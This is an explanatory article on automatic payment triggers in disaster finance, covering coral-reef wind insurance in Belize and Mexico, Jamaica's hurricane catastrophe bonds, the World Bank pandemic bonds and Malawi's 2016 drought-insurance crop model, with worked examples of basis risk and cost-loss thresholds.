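# Automated triggers that release money or aid, and how they fail

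## How a measurement becomes an automatic payment

An automatic trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts an action when a measured or forecast value crosses a threshold. The quantity being measured is called the index, and it is used as a proxy for harm that would take too long to inspect. For example, rainfall can be a proxy for lost crops. Insurers use triggers to pay governments after hurricanes and droughts, and aid agencies use them to release money before a flood arrives. In the United States, a rising unemployment rate can extend how long people can receive unemployment benefits, and a steep enough fall in share prices halts trading. More recently, AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by choosing and taking actions such as placing an order, can also move money without a person approving each payment.

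Whoever sets up such a rule gives up the chance to assess the situation before deciding whether to pay. This is often worthwhile, but it sometimes leaves people with damage and no money. A small insurance payment for a coral reef has all the usual parts and is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### One payment, from storm to divers

On 2 November 2022 Hurricane Lisa passed directly over Turneffe Atoll, a reef off Belize, as a Category 1 storm, the weakest class of hurricane. The MAR Fund, which raises money for conservation along the Mesoamerican Reef from Mexico to Honduras, had insured the site and collected $175,000. The insurance was parametric, meaning it paid according to an index rather than an assessment of the actual loss. PreventionWeb's profile of the policy, *Mesoamerican Reef (MAR) Fund Insurance Programme*, gives the terms.

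Hurricane waves break and shift coral colonies, and wind and rain carry debris onto the reef. Divers can stabilise the fragments or take them to nurseries, but this does far more good in the first six to eight weeks after a storm. The fund usually relied on philanthropic grants for projects lasting several years, and that money came too slowly for urgent repairs.

The contract uses wind speed as its index and takes the data from the US National Hurricane Center, which publishes each storm's position and sustained wind every six hours. A hurricane can cross a reef between two readings, so the contract joins the readings with a straight line and estimates the wind along it. If a storm had winds of 60 knots at one reading and 80 at the next, and entered the insured circle halfway between them, the contract would count 70 knots at that point.

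In 2022 the payout was a percentage of the site's $1.75m limit, and Lisa's 70-knot winds triggered 10 percent of it. The fund has since moved to fixed sums. In the 2024/25 version, four nested zones surround each reef, and the lowest threshold is 64 knots, the speed at which a storm becomes a hurricane. A 70-knot storm would now trigger a payout of $130,000 in the zone nearest Turneffe and nothing in the two outer zones, where a storm must reach 83 or 96 knots. The sums are based on how much the local repair crews can usefully spend, because the crews are small and cannot expand quickly.

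The calculation agent then certifies whether the storm met the contract's conditions. Here the agent was the insurance broker WTW, which is also the MAR Fund's broker, so a firm working for the buyer determines whether the buyer gets paid. The insurers can repeat the calculation themselves because it uses public data and a lookup table, but this arrangement would be alarming if the calculation required judgement.

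The event report comes two or three days after a hurricane leaves the area. After Hurricane Lisa, the two insurers' payments arrived 9 and 12 days after the report. The fund passed the money to the repair crews within 48 hours, according to WTW (2023). Actuarial Post's *3rd renewal and expansion of coral reef insurance programme* says the first divers were in the water within 15 days of the storm. They stabilised and repositioned 178 coral fragments.

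### Which number counts

The Mexican state of Quintana Roo bought an even simpler policy for its own stretch of reef. According to The Nature Conservancy's *A Post-Storm Response and Reef Insurance Primer* (2021), the payout depended on wind speed inside a polygon drawn on the sea. The policy paid $850,000, or 40 percent of the maximum, for winds of 100 knots, 80 percent for 130 knots, and the full $2.125m for 160 knots. It cost $250,000 for the year.

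Hurricane Delta entered the polygon before dawn on 7 October 2020. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Delta Advisory Number 11* (2020), issued at 4 a.m., put maximum winds at 115 miles an hour (100 knots), and the state collected $850,000. Nearly six months later, the center published its full review of the storm. *Hurricane Delta* (Cangialosi and Berg, 2021) put the winds at about 90 knots from three hours before that advisory until landfall, too low for any payment to be due under the policy.

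Both numbers were reasonable given the evidence behind them. Forecasters wrote the bulletin overnight while the storm was still moving, and the reviewers had months and more evidence. The $850,000 payout depended on which number the contract recognised, so the parties to any such contract have to settle in advance which version of the data is final. Surveys at two sites found severe damage to 5 percent of colonies and moderate damage to as many as 20 percent, so the reef needed the money even though the best available wind data would not support the payout.

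Part of the trouble was that the payout jumped at 100 knots. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, suggest payouts that rise gradually, where the benefit justifies the extra complexity. If Quintana Roo's payout had risen in a straight line from zero at 80 knots to $850,000 at 100, the two estimates would have produced payouts $425,000 apart, half the actual difference, though the wind speed would have been just as uncertain.

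Fernando Secaira reports in *Quintana Roo Case Study* (2026) that Hurricane Grace in 2021 produced no payout, though crews dealt with some 15,000 coral fragments, about as many as after Delta. Hurricane Beryl in 2024 brought $400,000. The insurers paid quickly after both Delta and Beryl, but only the payment to the state trust was automatic. The trust was slow to pass the money on and spent it on long-term restoration, so the emergency crews worked from local contributions and a separate MAR Fund reserve. The state has paid between $250,000 and $400,000 a year for this cover, or at least $1.5m in premiums from 2020 to 2025, against $1.25m in payouts. This is an ordinary price for insurance, but Secaira, who manages the project for The Nature Conservancy, now thinks the state could buy much less of it and put more into an emergency fund.

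### Why people accept such rules

The main argument for a trigger is that, without one, aid money has arrived too late. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed releasing aid money automatically in response to forecasts, and cited the Somali famine of 2011 as one example of the problem. Warnings began eleven months before the famine, but during several months of urgent warnings donors had funded only 47 percent of the humanitarian appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the agencies nearly doubled their request.

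Agencies may understand a warning and still fail to act on it, because donors dislike paying for a disaster that may not come, experts argue over the best response, and nobody in particular has the job of acting. Officials also fear being blamed if they act on a warning that proves wrong. That fear has some basis. In 1998, farmers in southern Africa planted less because of an El Niño drought forecast, the drought did not materialise, and a public backlash followed. With a trigger, the agency chooses the forecast level, the action, the budget and the responsible person before a warning arrives, when there is less pressure. It also accepts in writing that some of the money will be spent on disasters that don't happen.

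Investors have a separate reason to want fixed rules. Thompson and Gibbins contrast two schemes run by the Start Network, a group of aid organisations. In the Start Fund, a committee weighs each case. It has released money ahead of a disease outbreak in Madagascar and a surge of people across Costa Rica's border, events for which nobody had a usable index. Start Ready pays on triggers set in advance, so it can buy reinsurance against a year in which too many of them fire. A reinsurer can estimate how often rainfall will fall below a given level, but it has no comparable way to price the judgement of a rotating committee.

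The buyer gives up the committee's ability to notice something the index leaves out. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You writes that the buyer gets fast, rules-based payment but accepts basis risk, the risk that the payout will not match the harm. Jamaica has experienced both, with a hurricane bond that paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 and its full $150m after Melissa in 2025.

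### How triggers go wrong

A missed event is a harmful event that did not set off the trigger, as with Grace. A false alarm is when the trigger fires but the harm does not follow. Thompson and Gibbins, who surveyed and interviewed people working in the field, dislike the term "false alarm" because it makes a normal result of acting early sound like a malfunction. No forecast is perfect, so a scheme that never has false alarms is almost certainly missing disasters.

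Another failure, threshold drift, occurs when a threshold stays the same but changes in the world alter the risk it represents. If a payment is triggered by a river level that used to occur once in twenty years, and heavier rain now brings the river there every eight years, the fund will run out of money even though the contract hasn't changed. Designers usually set thresholds from past records, and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* warns that climate change and shifting populations have pushed present risks well beyond those records.

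Gaming means changing the measurement, or behaviour around it, to obtain or avoid the triggered action. Sparse data make gaming easier. Thompson and Gibbins describe two Mexican hurricanes, in 2014 and 2015, in which an amateur storm chaser's readings strongly influenced the pressure estimates that decided bond payouts. They worry that an insurer or a client could send its own observer and report the reading only if it was favourable, though they do not accuse anyone of cheating.

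Missed events and false alarms are both forms of basis risk, which Thompson and Gibbins sort by cause. Type I comes from the uncertainty of any single event, even when the forecast is sound. If a scheme pays out whenever a reliable forecast gives a 75 percent chance of flooding, no flood will follow one payout in four. Type II is model error, where the probabilities are wrong and floods forecast at 75 percent happen only half the time. They also briefly mention a "Type 0", in which people misunderstand what the scheme covers. For example, a government that expects money after any major disaster will feel cheated when the policy follows its terms and doesn't pay.

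A trigger has to fire many times before anyone can tell a faulty model from bad luck, and many schemes will not fire even four times in a decade. Suppose a trigger fires when the forecast probability of a disaster reaches 75 percent. If it has fired 40 times and been right 20 times, the model is almost certainly wrong. Being right two times out of four shows little, because a sound forecast would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

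These errors also burden a village more than its insurer. An insurer with many contracts can average Type I errors away, and it limits Type II errors by writing short contracts and updating the model at renewal. A village can't offset a missed payment after its own flood against a lucky payment somewhere else, and Thompson and Gibbins conclude that no amount of financial pooling changes this. *When does Forecast-based Insurance benefit* (2024) argues that, for drought cover in Malawi and Zambia, paying on a forecast can worsen the problem, because money spent early on a wrong forecast is no longer available once a loss is certain.

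Thompson and Gibbins define these types for forecasts, but the distinction also applies reasonably well to the reef policies, which pay on winds that have already blown. Studies of more than 200 Caribbean sites, cited by The Nature Conservancy, found that winds of 110 knots destroyed about 10 to 30 percent of live coral. This variation in damage at the same wind speed resembles Type I. A damage curve that underestimates damage at every wind speed would be Type II, and it would be hard to spot. WTW tested its simple trigger against its own fuller model of reef damage and found that the two agreed about past storms. That supports the simplification, but it is weaker evidence that either one matches the actual damage to coral.

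Labels for payout errors conflict across the literature. A study by Gao and colleagues, summarised in Artemis' *Basis risk a manageable, programmable feature of parametric triggers*, uses "Type 1" for unjustified payouts (false alarms) and "Type 2" for uncompensated losses (missed events), whatever their cause.

### When a chance is worth acting on

Suppose a government can prepare for a drought at a cost C of $1m, and preparing would avoid a loss L of $4m if the drought came. Let p be the drought's probability. Acting costs C whatever happens, and waiting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or

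p > C/L.

Here the threshold is 25 percent. The average avoidable loss is $0.8m at a 20 percent chance, which is less than the cost of preparing, and $1.2m at a 30 percent chance, which is more.

The rule favours acting on quite small chances when the stakes are high, as *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, says explicitly. It also means that one storm can need several thresholds. Artemis reported a worked example from Reask, a company that sells storm data, in which a naval base should evacuate non-essential staff at an 8 percent chance of winds above 60 knots but wait for a 33 percent chance before sending its ships to sea.

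People who have to act on warnings are often far more cautious than the simple rule suggests. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a British flood-alert pilot in which flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories in the study areas, or 25 percent. Under the simple rule, a 25 percent chance of flooding justifies any measure that would prevent losses of more than four times its cost. Emergency responders said they would do nothing beyond raising awareness if the probability was below 70 percent.

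One way to make sense of them is an extra cost of acting in vain, which the same paper writes as ΔC. It covers hauling supplies back to the warehouse and the damage to one's reputation. Acting now costs C plus (1 − p) × ΔC on average, and the threshold rises to

p > (C + ΔC)/(L + ΔC).

In the drought example, a ΔC of $1m raises the threshold from 25 to 40 percent. Raising it to 70 percent would take a ΔC of $6m, six times the cost of the preparation. Short notice may explain some of the responders' reluctance, since many needed more than two hours for most actions. Apart from that, they were either giving great weight to avoiding embarrassment or missing much of the benefit of the alerts.

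### Counting errors over a century

The cost-loss rule applies to one forecast at a time, but a trigger runs for years, so its designers need to know how its errors add up. Suppose a trigger catches 80 percent of droughts and fires in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 100 years with 20 droughts, it produces 16 hits, 4 missed events and 8 false alarms, and correctly does not fire in the remaining 72 years.

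Eight of the trigger's 24 activations are wrong, so its false alarm ratio is one third. Its false alarm rate, the share of drought-free years in which it misfires, is only 10 percent. The two names are easy to confuse, so METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a forecast-checking program, adds "(not Ratio)" after "false alarm rate" to distinguish them. The gap between the two figures widens as disasters become rarer. With only 5 droughts in the century, the same trigger would have 4 hits and 9 or 10 false alarms, so about 70 percent of its activations would be wrong.

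Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. How steep the trade is depends on the forecast's skill, and Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses a convenient curve for it. The curve holds constant the odds of firing in a drought year divided by the odds of firing in any other year, a ratio of 36 for this trigger. Rounded to whole years, with preparation still costing $1m each time, it gives:

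| Threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | Correctly quiet years | Total cost if L = $4m | Total cost if L = $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 7 | 4 | 76 | $45m | $87m |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | $40m | $64m |
| Low | 18 | 2 | 16 | 64 | $42m | $54m |

Never acting would cost $80m with the smaller loss and $200m with the larger one, and acting every year would cost $100m in both cases. All three thresholds would cost less than either policy, even the one for which nearly half the activations are false alarms.

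The cost-loss rule also applies to the differences between rows. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds two hits and eight false alarms, so only 20 percent of the extra activations are right. That is below the 25 percent needed when L is $4m, but well above the 10 percent needed when L is $10m. A trigger that is right two times in three can therefore still be too cautious if a missed drought is expensive enough.

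These totals are averages, and a government may care more about surviving its worst run of years. Stephenson worked through an example of a hazard with a one-in-thirty chance each day and a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. The average monthly loss was lowest when the system raised false alarms on about 8 percent of safe days. Losses in the worst months were lowest at 23 percent, because prevention is a steady expense and each missed event causes a large, sudden loss. An organisation that one bad season could ruin should therefore tolerate more false alarms than the rate that minimises its average loss.

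Roulston and Smith (2004), by contrast, found that a threshold above C/L can be worth more if people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms, because fewer warnings then get better compliance. This matters most for evacuations, which depend on people agreeing to leave. A bank transfer doesn't depend on such cooperation, though a government that has lost faith in its insurance policy can decline to renew it.

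## Catastrophe bonds for Jamaica's hurricanes and for pandemics

Jamaica covers part of its hurricane risk with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their principal to the insured party if a defined disaster occurs. The World Bank has issued three of them for the country, in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The second did not pay out after Hurricane Beryl but paid in full after Hurricane Melissa. The trigger followed its terms both times, so the dispute is about whether those terms were good.

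Investors hand over the money before any storm. In 2024, 15 of them bought the $150m bond, and the World Bank signed a separate insurance contract with Jamaica on matching terms. Jamaica pays a premium, and the investors earn a floating market rate plus 0.19 percent, plus a "risk margin" of 7 percent a year for the chance of losing their principal (World Bank, 2024). If no qualifying storm had come by the end of 2027, they would have got all their principal back. Since the bank already holds the cash, Jamaica doesn't have to worry about an insurer failing to pay, and a payout adds nothing to its debt.

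### Nineteen boxes on a map

The World Bank describes the 2021 bond as the first to use a "cat-in-a-grid" trigger for tropical cyclones. The grid divides Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes. Each box has its own threshold, in millibars, for the air pressure at the center of the storm. Lower pressure generally means stronger wind, so a storm has to be at or below the threshold to count.

After a hurricane, the calculation agent takes the storm's track and pressures from the US National Hurricane Center and plots them on the grid. The bond pays if the storm's centre entered a box while the pressure was low enough for that box. The lower the pressure, the larger the payout, from 30 to 100 percent of the principal. Payouts from several boxes can sometimes be added together, according to Artemis.

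Suppose a box in the $200m bond of 2026 starts paying at 950 millibars and pays in full at 900. The real scales vary from box to box, but with these numbers the share paid at a pressure P between the two would be

30% + 70% × (950 − P)/50.

A storm of 925 millibars would bring 65 percent, or $130m. One of 950 would bring $60m, and one of 951 would bring nothing.

Pressure has an advantage over wind as an index because meteorologists can measure it more precisely. At Beryl's peak, an instrument dropped into the eye measured 933 millibars, and *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025), the official review of the storm, estimated 932. The review's evidence for the peak wind ranged from about 135 to 147 knots.

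The bond also avoids a long wait for final data. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* explains that the agent uses the center's running track file, whereas older bonds required waiting weeks for a reviewed version. A review can overturn the number that decides a payout, as happened in Mexico after Hurricane Delta. Jamaica has not had this problem so far, because the reviews of Beryl and Melissa barely changed the pressures near the island.

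### Beryl misses

Beryl reached its lowest pressure on 2 July 2024, well to the east of Jamaica, and then weakened. The next day its centre passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of the coast, with a pressure of about 959 millibars and rising. Market analysts who plotted the track for Artemis found that it had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, but the storm was too weak to meet either. Beryl was strong enough to meet the 960-millibar threshold of the next closest box, but its centre passed outside that box.

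This was an early trade press analysis, though Plenum Investments, a fund that held the bond, reached the same conclusion. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's called it "a very close call" and said the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. That is hard to reconcile with the reported thresholds, which put the gap at about nine millibars when Beryl was closest. The near miss seems to have been mostly a matter of location. According to Artemis' *Hurricane Beryl not expected to trigger Jamaica cat bond loss, Plenum confirms*, a track slightly further north could have triggered the bond.

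Central pressure also doesn't measure rainfall. Beryl's strongest winds stayed just offshore, but much of Jamaica got 8 to 12 inches of rain, and freshwater flooding caused three of the four deaths that Beven and colleagues list for the country. A storm can do this kind of damage while its central pressure stays well above the contract's threshold.

Estimates of the total damage vary. Snape, in *Jamaica's $150 million payout rekindles parametric concerns, but ILS market holds firm*, gives losses of "roughly $32 billion" without specifying the currency. The figure matches an estimate from the Planning Institute of Jamaica, a state agency, which Stabroek News' *Hurricane Beryl wreaked $32b damage, sent Jamaican economy into decline* reports as $32.2bn, or 1.1 percent of a $2.9 trillion economy. These amounts are in Jamaican dollars, so the damage comes to roughly US$208m at about 155 to the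 US dollar. A loss of US$32bn would have exceeded the country's annual output of about US$19bn. Beven and colleagues give a much higher estimate of US$995m, but it covers "damage and loss", which may account for some of the gap.

Jamaica also had separate policies for cyclones and heavy rain with CCRIF, a regional insurer that sells parametric cover to Caribbean governments. Our Today's *Jamaica’s CCRIF insurance payout upped by additional US$10.3 million* reports that the cyclone policy paid US$16.3m and the rain policy US$10.3m. The total of US$26.6m was about 13 percent of the lower damage estimate and under 3 percent of the higher one.

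The Jamaican Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024), from two days after the storm, sets out the rest of the plan. The government would first spend its own reserves of J$4.5bn (about US$29m), then draw on a credit line of up to J$46bn (about US$300m) from the Inter-American Development Bank. CCRIF was the next layer, and the catastrophe bond was the top layer, for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall.

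### Melissa pays

Hurricane Melissa came ashore near New Hope, in the south-west, on 28 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) put its central pressure at 892 millibars, which was 48 millibars below the stricter of the two thresholds that Beryl had failed to meet. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* reports that the pressure was only about 921 millibars when the storm left the north coast. The 2026 bond has a similar grid, and Artemis understands that a pressure of 900 millibars or lower in any box could trigger a full payout.

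| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 15–20 nautical miles offshore | Direct landfall |
| Central pressure at or near Jamaica | 959mb | 892mb |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Damage estimate | US$208m to US$995m | US$8.8bn |
| Catastrophe bond payout | Nothing | US$150m |
| CCRIF payout | US$26.6m | US$91.9m |

The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, confirmed the full payout nine days after landfall, and Jamaica had received it by December (You). Jamaica's cyclone policy with CCRIF paid faster. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Jamaica knew within three days that the policy would pay, and the first US$8m arrived on 3 November, six days after landfall. The bond was quick by the standards of disaster aid, but its money came too late to pay for the first week.

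Even when its trigger works perfectly, the bond provides only emergency cash for a government whose tax revenue has just collapsed, and most of the money for rebuilding has to come from elsewhere. Caribbean National Weekly's *Hurricane Melissa damage in Jamaica now estimated at US$8.8 billion* reports a World Bank estimate of physical damage equal to 41 percent of Jamaica's 2024 output. The bond and CCRIF together covered less than 3 percent of that damage.

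### What $200m of cover costs

In May 2026 Jamaica bought a larger bond, with $200m of cover for four hurricane seasons. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives an "attachment probability", the chance of at least some payout in a year, of 3.86 percent. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one payout in four years is 1 − 0.9614⁴, or about 15 percent. The chance of a full payout is 1.08 percent a year, or about 4 percent over the four years.

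The expected loss is the average share of the principal that the bond pays out each year, counting all the years in which it pays nothing. Here it is 2.48 percent, or $4.96m. Dividing it by the attachment probability gives the average size of a payout when there is one:

2.48% ÷ 3.86% ≈ 64% of the principal, or about $128m.

Investors receive a risk margin of 6.75 percent, or $13.5m a year. If Jamaica's premium equals that margin, the country will pay $54m over four years for an expected payout of about $20m, or about $2.70 per dollar of expected payout. The purchase makes sense only if a dollar just after a catastrophic hurricane is worth more than $2.70 in an ordinary year. This is plausible but not obvious for a government that would otherwise have to cut spending or borrow during a disaster.

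The same calculation for all three bonds gives:

| Bond | Cover | Chance of a payout each year | Expected loss a year | Risk margin | Margin ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $185m | 2.37% | 1.52% | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $150m | 2.34% | 1.5% | 7% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | $200m | 3.86% | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |

Foreign donors paid for the 2021 bond. Jamaica paid for the 2024 one itself, and got by far the worst price of the three relative to the risk. Investors accepted much less per unit of expected loss on the third bond, even though Melissa had wiped out everything they put into the second, and 25 of them took part, up from 15.

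The rise in the chance of a payout is harder to interpret. Jamaica may have bought cover with thresholds that are easier to meet, but the World Bank also switched its risk modelling from AIR to Moody's RMS, and two models can give different probabilities for the same thresholds. One payout since 2021 is far too little experience to tell which model is right.

### Does such a bond suit a poor country?

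Less than three weeks after Beryl, Sara Jane Ahmed and Jwala Rambarran argued in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (2024) that Jamaica's bond protected its investors better than it protected Jamaica. Ahmed advises the V20, a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change, and Rambarran is a former governor of Trinidad and Tobago's central bank. Jamaica was due to pay $10.5m a year, or $42m over the bond's life. Its first bond had paid nothing after hurricanes Grace in 2021 and Ian in 2022. Ahmed and Rambarran added that, with so many small boxes, a storm could do serious damage across the island without meeting the threshold in any of them.

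The World Bank says the bond was never meant for such storms. Michael Bennett, who runs its structured finance work, told Fortune that catastrophe bonds are "for tail events" and that "The parameter isn’t the fine print, it is the print." When the bank and the government announced the bond that April, before Beryl, Jamaica's finance minister, Nigel Clarke, had already said it was for emergency costs after "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane".

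A bond would also be an expensive way to cover a storm like Beryl. Suppose such storms come once in ten years, and the 2024 bond had paid its minimum of $45m for each. That would add $4.5m a year to the expected payouts. Even if investors charged only twice the expected loss, well below any ratio in the table, the extra premium would be $9m a year. Over a decade, Jamaica would pay $90m and expect to receive $45m. Reserves and credit lines are cheaper for losses of that size and frequency, and Jamaica had both. George Richardson of the World Bank says in the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) that investors find bonds less attractive when they pay out more often.

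Ahmed and Rambarran would rather combine "hard" triggers such as air pressure with "soft" ones such as a declared state of emergency. They point out that the World Bank already does this with a line of credit for disasters. But a country has to repay a loan, so the lender loses little if the government declares an emergency too readily. If a bond used the same trigger, the government that declared the emergency would receive the investors' principal, so investors would either stay away or charge heavily for the risk.

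The argument over the bond continued after Melissa. In Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025), Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum, which lost money on the bond, said it was "actually a good thing" that it paid. Rambarran replied that it had taken a "black swan", an extremely rare event, to trigger the payout. Both are right, since the bond is meant to pay only for extremely rare events. Jamaica collected $150m after paying less than two years of premiums, at most $21m, but one lucky purchase is little evidence of whether the price was fair.

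The 30 percent minimum deserves more criticism than it has had. If Beryl had moved a few miles north into the box with the 960 threshold, Jamaica would have collected at least $45m for nearly the same storm. As with Quintana Roo's reef policy, a scale that started near zero would reduce the jump in payout at the threshold, and the money saved could fund slightly easier thresholds at the same expected loss. The 2026 bond keeps the minimum, so the smallest possible payout on its $200m of cover is $60m.

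### The pandemic bonds

Jamaica's bond pays out only if a storm's pressure is low enough for the box it passes through. Hurricane Beryl was strong enough to trigger a payout in a nearby box, but it did not pass through that one. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds required more conditions to be met at once, and those conditions did far more harm.

The pandemic bonds raised $320m, and swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond, added $105m. The money backed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the World Bank created after Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. The facility was supposed to get cash to poor countries early enough to stop the next outbreak from growing as large.

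For Ebola, the trigger required at least 250 deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country. A statistical test also had to show that cases were still growing, and a waiting period had to pass. Each condition has a sensible purpose. The minimum number of deaths excludes small clusters, and the second-country requirement excludes outbreaks that stay within one country. The growth test excludes epidemics that are already fading, and the waiting period excludes brief flare-ups and gives health ministries time to produce reliable counts.

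A trigger that requires several conditions can release money only once the last of them is met. If an outbreak reaches 250 deaths in week 8, the waiting period ends in week 12, and a second country records its twentieth death in week 15, the bond can't pay out before week 15. Adding another required condition can't make the payment earlier or catch an emergency that the trigger would otherwise have missed.

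Suppose that 100 outbreaks occur, of which 20 become emergencies that need outside money. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the errors shift as the conditions accumulate:

| Conditions | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Earliest payment in a typical emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 deaths | 18 | 2 | 20 | Week 8 |
| And still active after 12 weeks | 17 | 3 | 13 | Week 12 |
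| And 20 deaths in a second country | 12 | 8 | 4 | Week 15 |
| And cases still growing | 10 | 10 | 1 | Week 16 |

If the trigger depends only on deaths, more than half of the payments go to false alarms. Requiring all four conditions reduces that share to one in eleven, which would strongly appeal to investors, but half of the emergencies then receive no payment.

The conditions can also interfere with one another. A death toll never falls, so an outbreak that has passed 250 deaths will still pass that test a month later, but its growth can stop. A waiting period may therefore delay the decision until the epidemic has peaked and fails the growth test, so the bond releases no money for it.

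The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, about nine times the number the bonds required. But it caused only a handful of deaths in neighbouring Uganda, far short of the 20 required in a second country, so the bonds paid nothing. The second-country condition suited the West African epidemic, which started near where three small countries meet. Congo is about two thirds the size of western Europe, and an epidemic there can become very large without crossing a border.

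Because money can slow an epidemic but can't weaken a hurricane, the World Bank's defence of the Jamaican bond doesn't work for the pandemic bond. That defence would be that the cover was for international epidemics and this one stayed almost entirely in one country. But the second-country condition withheld the money until the disease had already spread in the way the money was supposed to prevent. If cases double every two weeks, an outbreak of 100 cases grows to 6,400 during a 12-week delay.

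Covid-19 met every condition for a payout, but slowly. Deaths passed 250 around when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, on 30 January 2020. The 12-week waiting period ran until late March, and the growth test delayed the payout until mid-April, when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. The payout is usually put at about $196m, the most the terms allowed for a coronavirus. The World Bank divided it among 64 of the poorest countries, an average of about $3m each. The bonds expired that July, and the bank did not issue a second set.

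The facility could have eased the trade-off by staging its payouts, with a small first payment based on deaths alone and large sums only when all four conditions were met. In the invented example, this would make small payments for 20 false alarms, but it would also reach eight emergencies that the full set of conditions misses, and the first money would arrive eight weeks sooner. The facility's separate cash window, which relied on expert judgement instead of the bonds' trigger, did send money to Congo while the bonds paid nothing.

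## Malawi's 2016 drought insurance and its crop model

The drought insurance that Malawi bought in 2015 paid out based on a computer model that used rainfall and other inputs. When a severe drought came, the model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, while the government and its partners estimated that 6.5 million needed food aid. The insurer later blamed most of the gap on an outdated assumption about which type of maize farmers grew.

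Malawi's insurer was African Risk Capacity, which the African Union set up in 2012 to help governments prepare for disasters and pay for the response. It began selling drought cover in 2014, with capital from Britain and Germany, and had an early success in Mauritania. According to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), Mauritania received about $6.3m in January 2015 after a poor rainy season. Families were getting rice and oil by April, two months before the hungry season usually starts.

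### From rainfall to dollars

The insurer's software, Africa RiskView, starts with satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critique published by the charity ActionAid, describes how it worked in Malawi. The software assumed that farmers sowed maize once 20mm of rain had fallen in a ten-day period. From then on it compared the rain with the water that the chosen crop needed at each stage of growth. It treated 95 percent of the rain as soaking into the soil, and carried up to 50mm of any surplus into the next period. At the end of the season this gave a water-stress index, which is roughly

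100 × water available to the crop ÷ water the crop needed.

The software then compared each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons. Where the index was unusually low, the software used stored data on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the shortfall would affect. It multiplied that number by a fixed cost of helping each person, about $42 in the policy's figures.

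Malawi's policy began to pay when the modelled cost passed $58.58m, equivalent to about 1.39 million people. By Reeves' calculation it then paid about 27 percent of the excess, up to a limit of $30m. If N is the number of people affected, the payout below that limit was about

27% × ($42 × N − $58.58m).

With 2.1 million people affected, the modelled cost would be $88.2m and the payout about $8m. The full $30m would require about 4 million.

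Each country has to adapt the software to its own farming. In Malawi, a working group of government specialists did this with the insurer's staff. They chose a maize crop that takes 120 to 140 days to grow.

### Two counts of one drought

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7m for the 2015/16 season. The rains started late, and long dry spells and unusual heat followed. Midway through the season, the software estimated that millions of people were affected. Several weeks of heavy rain then reduced the estimate to 20,594 people and the modelled cost to less than $1m. The estimate included only people in two central districts, although field assessments found the worst damage in the south.

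The president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. The same month, the government's coordinator for the scheme and other members of the working group refused to sign the software's end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they had seen. In May, a government committee that works with UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people were in need.

Africa RiskView is meant to isolate the effect of one season's drought, while the committee counted people who would go hungry for any reason, including the previous year's floods and high food prices. That could explain a gap of a few million people between the two counts, but not why the software found almost nobody affected.

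### The wrong maize

African Risk Capacity (2016) said that the satellite rainfall data agreed with readings from Malawi's own gauges, but some of the country's technicians told e-Pact that they had found a correlation of only 60 percent between the two. The insurer found no fault in the rainfall data that would explain the miss, so it examined later steps in the calculation.

A researcher from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources visited five districts in May, then ran a national household survey in August and September. The survey showed that farmers had been switching to maize that matures in about 90 days, which according to Reeves made up 60 percent of the maize planted that season.

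A simplified example shows why the length of the season matters. Suppose that both kinds of maize need the same amount of water in every ten-day period, and that the rain meets this need except during a 30-day dry spell in the middle of the season. Ignoring any water stored in the soil, the index would be:

| | 90-day maize | 130-day maize |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day periods in the season | 9 | 13 |
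| Periods with enough rain | 6 | 10 |
| Periods with no rain | 3 | 3 |
| Index | 67 | 77 |

If a normal year scored 75, the same rain would count as a drought for the first crop but not the second. The damage was probably worse than such an index shows, because a three-week dry spell hit the short-season maize while it was flowering, and the heavy rain later in the season came too late to save it.

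When the insurer reran the software with 90-day maize, the estimated number of people affected rose from 20,594 to about 2 million, enough for a payout of $8.1m.

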